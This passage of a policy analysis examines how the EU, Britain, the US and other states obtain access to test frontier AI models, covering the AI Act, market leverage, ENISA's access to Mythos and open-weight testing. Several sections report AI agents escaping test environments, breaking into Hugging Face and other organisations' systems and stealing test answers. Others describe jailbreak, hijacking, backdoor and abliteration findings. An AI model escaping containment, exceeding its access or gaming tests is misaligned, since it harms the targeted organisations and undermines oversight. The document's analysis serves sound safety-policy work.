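Article 2(8) exempts any research, testing or development on a model from the Act until its developer places the model on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* adds that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before that point. The Commission therefore has no general right to test a model before release, the kind of access Britain has negotiated and values most.

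A few duties begin before launch. A company has to notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing a model with systemic risk. Article 55 also requires the provider to assess risks from the model's "development" as well as its sale and use. These provisions are consistent with Article 2(8) if a developer that plans to sell in the EU has to prepare its assessment during development and can be held to it after launch. The notification gives the Commission early warning of the model, but the Commission still can't demand to test it before launch.

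If none of the American organisations that received Mythos 5.1 in September used it in the EU, Anthropic had not placed it on the EU market, and the Commission could not demand access to it. Anthropic's sales of other models in Europe do not change this, because the Commission's powers apply to each model separately. The Act might still cover a model with such a restricted release in three ways.

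If an American customer, such as a New York bank with a Frankfurt office, lets its European staff use the model, the Commission could argue that the developer has supplied it for use in the EU. The developer can prevent this by forbidding use outside the United States and blocking European connections.

The developer may also use the model in its own business. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a company places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own system and then sells that system or puts it into service. Purely internal uses that don't affect anyone's rights are exempt, unless the model has systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also mentions internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others. The Commission would have a reasonable case if a developer didn't release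 its best model but had engineers in Dublin who wrote code with it, or used it to screen every question that European customers sent to a weaker model. The case would be weak if only staff in California used the model, and only for research.

The third possibility is that the developer sells the same model in another form. Fable 5, for example, went on general sale but has the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5. By demanding employee-level access to the model behind Fable 5, the Commission could probably study most of what made Mythos 5 sensitive, including how the model behaves without Fable 5's filters. Restricting one version therefore doesn't protect a model from evaluation if another version is on sale in the EU.

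A developer can avoid all three by offering a model only in the United States, keeping it out of its European offices and products, and releasing no weaker version of it in Europe. A developer is most likely to accept these limits for a model with unusually dangerous abilities, since it would want to restrict such a model anyway. The Act is therefore least useful for the models that a government would most want to test. Attackers could still steal such a model's weights or misuse a customer's account, and the model might affect Europe before the Commission had any right to examine it.

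The gap also gives the US government some control over when the EU can begin testing. If it asks developers to give American organisations access first, as it did in 2026, the Commission has to wait until the developers open access to Europeans, and it would have no claim against them for the delay.

### The requests of August and November 2026

On 31 July, two days before the enforcement powers took effect, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the summer's hacking incidents before the public knew. One official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally", according to the Indian Express.

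The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides them into two sets. In the first, the Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, tests by outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said not every provider received a request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with some of them.

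In October several outlets reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) traces this to a Euronews report of 14 October, which said that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient and sent them requests. Constantin's outlet, TNW, had not verified the report. Punto Informatico also described an investigation and wrote that the AI Office had sent its requests on the Scientific Panel's advice. This seems inconsistent with the dates, because the panel met about the incidents on 9 October, when the first requests were already six weeks old.

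Virkkunen's speeches on 9 and 14 October support a different account. She described requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same topics as in August. Security included whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape. She was most likely describing the August requests, which covered containment as a general practice. Neither speech, as Constantin reports them, mentions a separate request about the Hugging Face attack.

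Virkkunen was more specific in Lisbon in November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports her saying that the companies had answered the first requests and that the AI Office was analysing their replies. On Friday 6 November, the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents themselves: how many there had been, which happened in Europe, and which models were involved. The companies had reported incidents, but Virkkunen said the Commission did not have the full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

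The November questions are therefore the first that the Commission has publicly confirmed were about the escaped agents. Virkkunen also said it was possible to open investigations, which suggests the Commission had not yet opened one, despite the October headlines.

Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* pointed out in October that it was not publicly known whether the EU's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic were simple letters or formal decisions. The difference matters more for AI systems than for models. A company may lawfully leave a simple request about a system unanswered, but Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any Article 91 request about a model.

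The Commission has not announced any evaluation under Article 92, and Virkkunen's remarks in Lisbon concern only requests for information. The Commission's right to employee-level access is still untested, and nobody outside the Commission can say how long a developer would take to provide that access or how much the developer would contest.

### Agents that leave the test environment

The November questions have brought a dispute over Article 2(8) closer to a decision. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and Anthropic's models entered three organisations' systems in the same way. Lawyers quoted in the press argue that the Act doesn't apply to these incidents because Article 2(8) excludes the testing of models before they go on the market. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official replied that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing,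 but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face.

The official's reply resembles the effects principle in competition law. International law would probably allow the EU to adopt such a rule for AI models, but the legislature chose a different one. Under Article 2, the Act applies to a provider only if it places the model on the EU market, and an agent that breaks into a company's servers has not been supplied to anyone in the course of a commercial activity. The definition of systemic risk refers to effects on the EU market and on public security, but it describes which risks a provider has to manage once the Act covers its model.

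The Commission could also rely on the last sentence of Article 2(8), under which the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act uses this phrase for planned trials in which a company tests a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and which require a written plan. An agent loose on the internet is in real-world conditions, but OpenAI believed that its agents were isolated, so it was not running a planned trial of this kind. Even if the exclusion didn't apply, the Commission would still have to show that the Act covered the model.

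The Commission's case is much stronger if a model was already on sale in the EU when it escaped. Article 2(8) exempts testing only before a model goes on the market, so it would not cover a cyber test on a released model. The provider would also have to manage the model's systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has asked which models were involved, and how far it can take the matter may depend on the answer.

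Even when a model is on sale, a break-in is a serious incident under the Act only if it causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An agent that steals the answers to a test may have caused none of these. OpenAI and Anthropic reported incidents, but both have signed the code of practice, so their reports don't show that they accept the Commission's view of the law.

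Judging by the Act's wording, the lawyers seem to be right about models never offered in the EU, and the Commission seems to be right about models already on sale there. The companies have little reason to seek a court ruling while the Commission is only asking questions, because they can answer without conceding that the Act applies. They would have more reason to go to court if the Commission demanded access to an unreleased model on the grounds that the model had escaped during testing. If the Commission won, it would gain access to unreleased models after such accidents, which the Act does not otherwise give it.

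## Can access to a national market substitute for legal powers?

By September 2026 ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, although the European Commission had not publicly ordered either company to provide one. Companies sometimes cooperate without an order because they want to keep selling in a country. A state can use market-access leverage by threatening to restrict a company's sales there. This could help a state that has no testing statute or can't enforce one abroad.

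### The developer's calculation

A developer that cares only about money will grant access when

C < p × L

Here C is the net burden on the developer of giving the tester access, p is the probability that the state will punish a refusal, and L is the developer's loss if it does. C includes engineers' time and the risk that the tester leaks something, minus any benefits, such as free advice about the model's weaknesses, so it can be negative.

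Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $65 billion. The AI Act's maximum fine for refusing access, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, would be $1.95 billion. The other numbers in this example are invented. Letting a European agency query the model with its safeguards off would cost the company $20 million, and it sees a 5 per cent chance that refusing would lead to the maximum fine. Its expected loss from refusing is 0.05 × $1.95 billion, or $97.5 million, so it grants access. It would do the same at any probability above about 1 per cent. If the agency wanted a copy of the weights, and the company put the cost of the leak risk at $500 million, the company would refuse unless it thought the chance of the fine was above about 26 per cent.

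A small country has less leverage. If it provides 0.5 per cent of the company's revenue, and the company keeps 40 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, a year's ban would cost the company $130 million. If the chance of a ban is 10 per cent, the expected loss is $13 million, less than the cost of access.

When the home state objects, the company has to add the expected penalty at home to the cost of access:

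C + q × H < p × L

Here q is the probability that the home state will punish the company for granting access, and H is the cost of that punishment to the company. Under a binding export order like the one of June 2026, the company could face criminal charges. If H is $10 billion and q is 90 per cent, access costs $9.02 billion in total, and the company would refuse even if it were certain to receive the maximum European fine. The order would probably also reduce L, since the Commission would struggle to justify a large fine against a company for obeying its own government.

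An informal request from the home state has a less predictable effect. If ignoring it carries a 5 per cent chance of losing $1 billion of business, the expected cost of giving access is $70 million, and the company still gives it. If the chance is 10 per cent, the expected cost is $120 million, and the company refuses.

| Situation | Cost of granting access | Expected loss from refusing | Decision |
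|---|---|---|---|
| The EU asks to query the model | $20 million | $97.5 million | Grant |
| The EU asks for the weights | $500 million | $97.5 million | Refuse |
| A small country asks to query the model | $20 million | $13 million | Refuse |
| The EU asks to query it; the home state has requested a refusal (5 per cent risk) | $70 million | $97.5 million | Grant |
| The EU asks to query it; the home state forbids access | $9.02 billion | $97.5 million | Refuse |

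The company can also keep the model out of the market. It then loses only the profit it would have made from that model there, which limits how much the state can gain by raising its fines. If the company never meant to sell the model in Europe, it loses no profit. A state could threaten the company's other products instead, but under the AI Act the Commission's powers apply to each model separately.

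### The EU's pursuit of Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model only to participants in Project Glasswing. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* describes an inner circle of 12 American technology companies, plus 40 organisations that Anthropic did not name. Politico contacted officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only the German agency confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about the model, and it had not been able to test the model, although AISI already had.

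The Commission spent weeks asking for access. By 11 May it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without success, according to Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, quoted in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026). Anthropic also declined an invitation to a European Parliament hearing on 6 May, citing short notice. That month, 30 members of the Parliament from six political groups wrote to Commissioner Henna Virkkunen to demand access for ENISA.

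Regnier then said that once the Commission's new powers, due in August, took effect, it would "ensure to receive, if needed", access to Mythos (LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told the Parliament that Anthropic would come under her office's jurisdiction from 2 August if it wanted to operate in the EU. But Mythos Preview was not on the EU market, so the new powers would not have covered it. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, had told Politico in April that this was why the EU was on the sidelines.

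During the same weeks, George Osborne, the former British chancellor who runs OpenAI's work with governments, wrote to the Commission offering access to ChatGPT 5.5-Cyber, a model built for security work. Schaefer reports that the offer covered the AI Office, European businesses and national governments, and included briefings from OpenAI's engineers. LaCasse interprets it as OpenAI's attempt to present itself as an alternative to Anthropic. OpenAI probably saw C in the inequality as negative, because giving access won it goodwill with governments that might become customers.

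At the end of May, Commission officials travelled to San Francisco to ask Anthropic for its Mythos model, as Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported. Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

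ENISA still couldn't use the model because the EU first had to set up a secure way of using it, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. A source told Pisonero Hernández that the priority was now to agree terms with Anthropic (*Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). The two sides then argued for months about the type and scope of access, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

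The US directive of 12 June interrupted these talks. In response, Regnier said that emergency measures should "not be discriminatory against partners", according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the order cut ENISA off, but ENISA had no working access at the time. The article also reports that two security companies, Dragos and Cisco, kept their access to Mythos Preview. The directive named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched on 9 June. If Anthropic's offer in May was for Mythos Preview, the directive did not expressly forbid it, though Anthropic may have been reluctant to add a foreign agency to the programme that week. Even after the Commerce Department withdrew the directive on 30 June, Mythos 5 remained available only to approved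 American organisations.

On 10 September, almost six weeks after the Commission's powers took effect, Regnier announced that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. He said the agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). OpenAI had released Astra on 3 September, so ENISA had it within about a week, as The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* points out. Mythos reached ENISA five months after its first announcement.

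### What ENISA's access allows

ENISA received Mythos 5 three months after its launch. It did not receive Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released nine days before Regnier's announcement. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA may use the model only for defence. Defensive use could still include simulated attacks, since testers have to know what a model can break to defend against it, but the terms are not public.

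Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration ENISA is testing, or whether Anthropic has turned off the model's filters. It is also unclear whether ENISA can pass its results to the AI Office. The Next Web notes that nobody has explained what would happen if the tests found a serious problem.

The results may take some time. ENISA's 2026 assessment of cybersecurity in the EU, which covers the two years to July, kept the threat level at "substantial". The rating does not yet account for AI, because the agency is still evaluating AI's effects (Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026)). The Commission and ENISA are also planning a secure testing platform with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. They expect it to be ready at the end of 2026, so ENISA began its tests of Mythos 5 without it.

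In October ENISA was also testing models from the French developer Mistral to see how well they find, fix and exploit vulnerabilities, according to ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026). Mistral is based in the EU, so ENISA doesn't need to worry about an American export order. But Mistral's models are well behind the American ones, so ENISA learns less about the most serious dangers by testing them.

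### Whether the EU's market made the difference

The Commission has not said whether pressure led to the agreement. Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic". Article 55 of the AI Act sets out developers' duties and gives no agency a right to test, although The Next Web presents ENISA's access as an early example of Article 55 being applied.

Some evidence suggests that market access influenced Anthropic's offer. Anthropic made the offer after weeks of public criticism, and nine or ten days later it put Fable 5 on general sale. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, and selling it in Europe allowed the Commission to demand access to that model from August. Anthropic must have been planning the launch when it made the offer, and may have preferred to agree terms with ENISA rather than wait for a formal demand. This is only an inference from the dates, since Anthropic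 has not explained the offer.

But the offer came two months before the Commission could have ordered anything, and Britain had received Mythos Preview in April with a smaller market and no testing law. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested to Schaefer that Anthropic wanted the best outside testers and the lowest risk of a leak. He thought AISI had a proven record, while the AI Office was "an unknown quantity". The Decoder makes a similar argument. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and can pay above normal government rates, whereas the AI Office had struggled to hire. A competent tester lowers C for a developer and gives it more useful results. Britain seems to have got its access by keeping C low, which a state can do without making threats.

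The US government's position probably affected the timing of ENISA's access to Mythos more than the Commission's new powers did. Schaefer reports that the US government opposed any wider access to the model in May, and Anthropic was still discussing foreign partners with the government after June. If US officials approved ENISA's access in late August or early September, that would explain the timing at least as well as the start of the EU's powers on 2 August.

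The inequality represents a refusal as a single decision, but Anthropic spent most of this period negotiating. A developer that is still negotiating has not refused, so it is hard to punish, and the model becomes less useful to test as the talks continue. A state with a large market can reduce this problem by setting a public deadline for access and by preparing a secure facility and trained staff before it asks.

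### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

Data-protection regulators have restricted foreign AI products more readily than any testing body has. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted millions of users with a free chatbot. Italy's data-protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored that data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, though many people could still reach the website.

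The Italian authority therefore got neither a test nor a satisfactory explanation. It had done better with OpenAI. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The service returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check. OpenAI evidently wanted the Italian market enough to make these changes.

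South Korea's privacy regulator got more from DeepSeek. The company appointed a local agent, admitted that it had not paid enough attention to Korean law, and suspended new downloads in February 2025. The regulator examined the app and found that it was sending users' prompts to an affiliate of ByteDance, TikTok's owner. DeepSeek stopped the transfers and revised its privacy policy, and the app returned to Korean stores at the end of April.

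The Korean regulator's technical test covered only where the app sent data. It did not test whether the model could help someone attack a network or make a weapon, and privacy law would have been a poor basis for demanding such a test. The two governments also had little reason to use access to their markets to get DeepSeek's model for testing, because the company had published the weights.

### OpenAI in Canada and Australia

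In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June because of violent content, but had not told the police. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's staff to Ottawa and said afterwards he was disappointed that they had not brought substantial new safety measures. Within days the company promised to refer more cases to the police and to set up a direct contact with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police.

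Canada had no law on testing frontier models, so Solomon relied on public anger and the possibility of new legislation. He got explanations from OpenAI and a change in how it behaves. Canada's AI safety institute was also reportedly going to review the company's procedures. That review could be useful, but it would examine how OpenAI handles dangerous users, not what its models can do.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* lists Australian websites among the targets of the AI agents that escaped from several developers and evaluators, including OpenAI, in 2026. A government in this position first needs to know what the agents did and whether they left anything behind, and the developer's logs are the best source for this. It is unclear whether Australia got anything beyond explanations from OpenAI. Australia had already signed a memorandum with Anthropic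 around the start of April 2026, months before the incidents became public, that provides for joint safety evaluations with its AI safety institute.

After an incident, governments have mostly obtained explanations and promises. These are easy for a developer to provide, and the company usually wants to give its own account anyway. The EU's AI Office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. Only ENISA is known to have received models after a public pressure campaign, and the pressure may not have been the reason.

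### Where the leverage runs out

Developers have kept products out of Europe before. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but did not offer it in the EU until July, after Irish regulators had asked about privacy. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next models that handle both text and images in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Both companies gave up some European business for a time but kept selling their other products there. A government that demands a test may therefore deprive its own hospitals and companies of a useful model without learning anything about it.

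The home state can also punish the testing state. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, which Canada dropped two days later. In December the US trade representative threatened restrictions on European service companies, including Mistral, in response to EU rules on American technology firms. The Next Web reports that the Commission has since agreed to cut back parts of the AI Act on competitiveness grounds, while Washington treats European technology rules as a trade issue. If a developer expects its government to retaliate, it will assume that the testing state is less likely to carry out its threat. This lowers p, and the state's willingness to impose a fine then matters more than the maximum fine.

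Smaller states usually lack even a credible threat. A study of twenty jurisdictions by Schwab and colleagues looked for rules in four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of these areas and eleven have them in all four, but only five have more than one provision in each. About four in five of the responsible bodies received their mandates before governments began regulating general-purpose AI. The prohibitions concern how a system is used nearly four times as often as what it can do.

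Most of these states would therefore struggle to name a penalty for refusing a test. A regulator could invoke another law the company might be breaking, such as a privacy law, but it could then lawfully demand only what serves that law's purpose. A few countries are trying to change this. Schwab and colleagues mention that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the sample's most demanding duties for developers, and that Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members.

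Anton Leicht, whose argument the study examines, thinks middle powers should not try to constrain frontier developers through domestic law. He argues that technology laws used to work abroad partly because few people outside the industry paid attention to them, and that the US government now regards control over domestic AI development as a strategic necessity. He thinks these states should instead regulate how people use AI models on their territory. This is probably good advice for a small country acting alone. However, a government would not learn from rules on use whether a model can break into its power stations, and an attacker will not follow those rules.

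Small states could combine their markets. Suppose ten countries like the one in the earlier example jointly threaten a ban. A ban would cost the company $1.3 billion in profit, so at the same 10 per cent chance of a ban, its expected loss would be $130 million, well above the $20 million cost of one test. But if each country insisted on its own test, the total cost would be $200 million and the company would refuse. The countries would have to agree on a single tester, and the company could still try to divide them by offering one of them a data centre.

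A company can also meet a region's demands only in that region. EU privacy law spread around the world partly because companies rebuilt their data systems to comply and saw no point in running a second, weaker system elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues cite Christoph's argument that AI rules will spread less easily, because a company can offer the same model everywhere while giving full safety documents to European customers and minimal ones to others. Iradukunda, by contrast, argues that companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models will follow it worldwide, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and making a separate version for each market would be expensive.

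Each seems to be right about a different stage of testing. Access is easy to confine to one region, since Anthropic can give ENISA an account without giving one to Brazil. If ENISA then finds a flaw, users in Brazil also benefit if Anthropic fixes it by retraining the model, but not if it adds a filter only for European customers. A country that relies on the EU's leverage may get a safer model, but it won't necessarily get the test results.

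### Procurement and data centres

A government that buys AI services can also put a right to test them in the contract. The developer consents by signing, so the government doesn't need a statute that applies abroad. The contract could require access to new versions before release, the developer's own test results, and an account with reduced safeguards for the country's testing institute. If the developer breaches the contract, the government can stop paying.

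This works only if the contract is valuable enough. At the same 40 per cent margin, a government would have to spend $50 million a year for the developer to earn the $20 million that access costs in the example. A ministry that buys a few thousand chatbot subscriptions has little to bargain with, but a national health service or a group of countries buying together might have enough. The home state can also bargain with its purchases, and its budget is much larger. Schaefer notes that Anthropic was left out of a deal to supply AI tools for classified American networks after it resisted some military uses of its models. A purchase contract also can't secure access from a developer that doesn't want the government as a customer, and an export order would override it.

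Some countries can also bargain for testing when developers want to build data centres there. Developers need land, electricity and permits on a very large scale, and a government can make its help conditional on testing. In December 2025 OpenAI and NextDC, an Australian data-centre company, announced plans for a site in Sydney costing about A$7 billion. A host government could ask for testing rights before it approves a grid connection for such a project.

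Economists who studied mining noticed that a government's bargaining position often improves after a foreign company has built its mine, because the company can't take the mine away. They call this the obsolescing bargain. A data centre is similar in some ways, because it gives the host country property that a court can seize, which the country would lack if the developer served its customers from abroad. But the model is the valuable part, and the developer can delete the weights from the data centre remotely or never store them there. The developer may also rent the building from a local company, which would then bear most of the loss from a seizure.

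Many governments will hesitate to make testing a condition of hosting a data centre because they want the data centre so badly. Schwab and colleagues observe that much national AI policy aims to secure a fair share of the benefits, including computing power, and that for many governments this is more urgent than reducing risk. If one country requires testing, the developer can build in a neighbouring country that doesn't. Developers are more likely to accept the condition where a country has something rare to offer, such as plentiful cheap electricity, or where several possible hosts agree to ask for the same thing.

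## What can a government test without the developer's consent?

A government with no testing law, no agreement with a developer and no large market can still test an open-weight model by downloading the weights and running the model itself. It can also buy access to a closed model like any other customer, but testing is harder because the developer sets the terms and can close the account.

### Running a downloaded model

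On 16 June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the American testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, where developers share models, and ran them on cloud servers they controlled. They sent no queries to Z.ai's service. To rule out mistakes in their setup, they first reproduced the scores Z.ai had published on two standard tests. Then they ran their own tests, including private ones whose questions Z.ai is unlikely to have trained the model on.

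Z.ai had no opportunity to refuse any of this. The main legal limit on such a test is the licence that comes with the weights, and licences mostly concern businesses. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, for example, requires a company that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement before any commercial use if its annual revenue exceeds $20 million (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). A government institute that only runs tests would probably not need such an agreement.

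Hardware is a bigger obstacle. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes. Nvidia's H200, one of the chips CAISI used for GLM-5.2, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a tester would need twelve of them just to hold the model. A small state could instead pay one of the companies that host K3, but its test questions would then pass through that company's computers. Willison counted seven such companies on the marketplace OpenRouter when the weights came out.

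A tester can also remove the model's trained refusals, either by further training or by altering the weights directly (abliteration). A competent criminal can do the same, so the altered model is a better guide to the danger than the original. Government testers have used little of this freedom in their published work. CAISI left every model's trained refusals in place and treats its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, says its testers made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models and probably underestimated them slightly.

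### What the tester still lacks

A government that relies on downloading the weights usually can't test a model before its release. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, a month after the model came out. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release, according to 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). That would still be too late to affect the release. When Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards in June, Anthropic could add a new filter for every user. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old one.

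The tester also lacks the training records. ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?* points out that most Chinese developers publish the weights but keep the full training data private. Without that data, a tester has difficulty telling whether a model did well on a public test because the answers were in its training data. The tester also has a harder time finding a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input. A tester can run a model for months without trying that input. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November, in a joint report on Chinese models, that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how these models behave.

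The developers also publish little about their own safety tests. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 model releases by nine large Chinese companies and found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent. Only nine of those releases had results available by launch. The companies may have run tests that they didn't publish, but a foreign government can't see those without their help.

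A test of downloaded weights also reveals little about the developer's own service. That service may have filters, and the developer can monitor customers and ban those who misuse it. CAISI warns that tests of Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own service might give different results, especially on safeguards. A regulator worried about a popular chatbot therefore has to test the chatbot as well as the weights.

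### The Kimi K3 assessment

AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public. They published their findings on 23 July 2026, a week after the launch and four days before the weights were released, according to Willison. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does not identify who was running the model. It gives K3's "hosting setup" as the reason for using only a selection of tests, and AISI planned to run its usual tests once it could download the weights.

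Early access gave the testers a few days before the release became irreversible, which testers of open models rarely get. But they could have lost that access at any time. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after launch because it had run short of computing power.

The main test was ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each one, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24 per cent. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution,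 the most severe result, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

Small differences between such scores may not mean much. CAISI's own report of 8 July had given GLM-5.2 only 21.4 per cent on the same benchmark.

In the 32-step attack on the simulated corporate network, the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, Kimi K3 averaged 17, and GLM-5.2 reached only step 11. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, but the network had no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers concluded only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once given access.

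The American models ran with their system-level safeguards off, so the scores fairly measure how far Moonshot is behind in ability. But they overstate the difference in what a criminal could get from each model, because the public American versions have filters, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

The comparison also required the consent of the American developers, who had to supply their models with the filters off. It did not necessarily require Moonshot's. A state without such an agreement could run the same tests on K3, but it would have to take the American models' scores from other governments' publications.

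### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

CAISI has tested DeepSeek's models by the same method it used for GLM-5.2. In 2025 it compared three of them with four American models, and TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that it ran the weights locally instead of using the companies' APIs. (This can apply only to models with public weights, since most of the American ones were closed.)

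NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports tests of hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow the malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models. With a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

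These findings warrant caution because Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, presented them as proof that "American AI dominates", and CAISI's mandate includes promoting American technology. But another government can download the same DeepSeek models and repeat the public tests, which is harder with a closed model.

In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. The estimates differed largely because the tests did. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91. On PortBench, a private software test that DeepSeek could not have prepared for, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 60. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did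 badly. It also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, which makes the evaluation seem less promotional.

A government that relied on DeepSeek's figures would have judged V4 Pro about six months more advanced than CAISI did. Governments can correct this kind of error by testing the weights, which doesn't require DeepSeek's cooperation.

### What a state that tests only open models would miss

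AISI's July study estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months before it. On the simulated corporate network, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

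A state that tested only GLM-5.2 in June 2026 would have seen roughly what closed models could do in February, or the previous November for long attacks. It would have missed Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April whose gains in cyber ability AISI counts among the largest it has observed. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview at 57.2 per cent. The state might have concluded that AI was still fairly poor at turning a software flaw into a working attack, although Anthropic had given selected companies a model that was much better at it two months earlier.

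AISI's estimate also describes the gap on the day an open model comes out. After that, the state's knowledge becomes more outdated until someone releases a better open model.

How much this matters depends on which attackers the state fears. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their best models for exploiting software flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so an ordinary criminal will often find an open model easier to get. Testing open models is therefore a good way to measure the threat from criminals, but a poor way to measure what a foreign intelligence service could do with a stolen closed model. A state that tests only open models also loses the benefit of the delay, because it learns what new attacks look like only after anyone can download a model capable of them.

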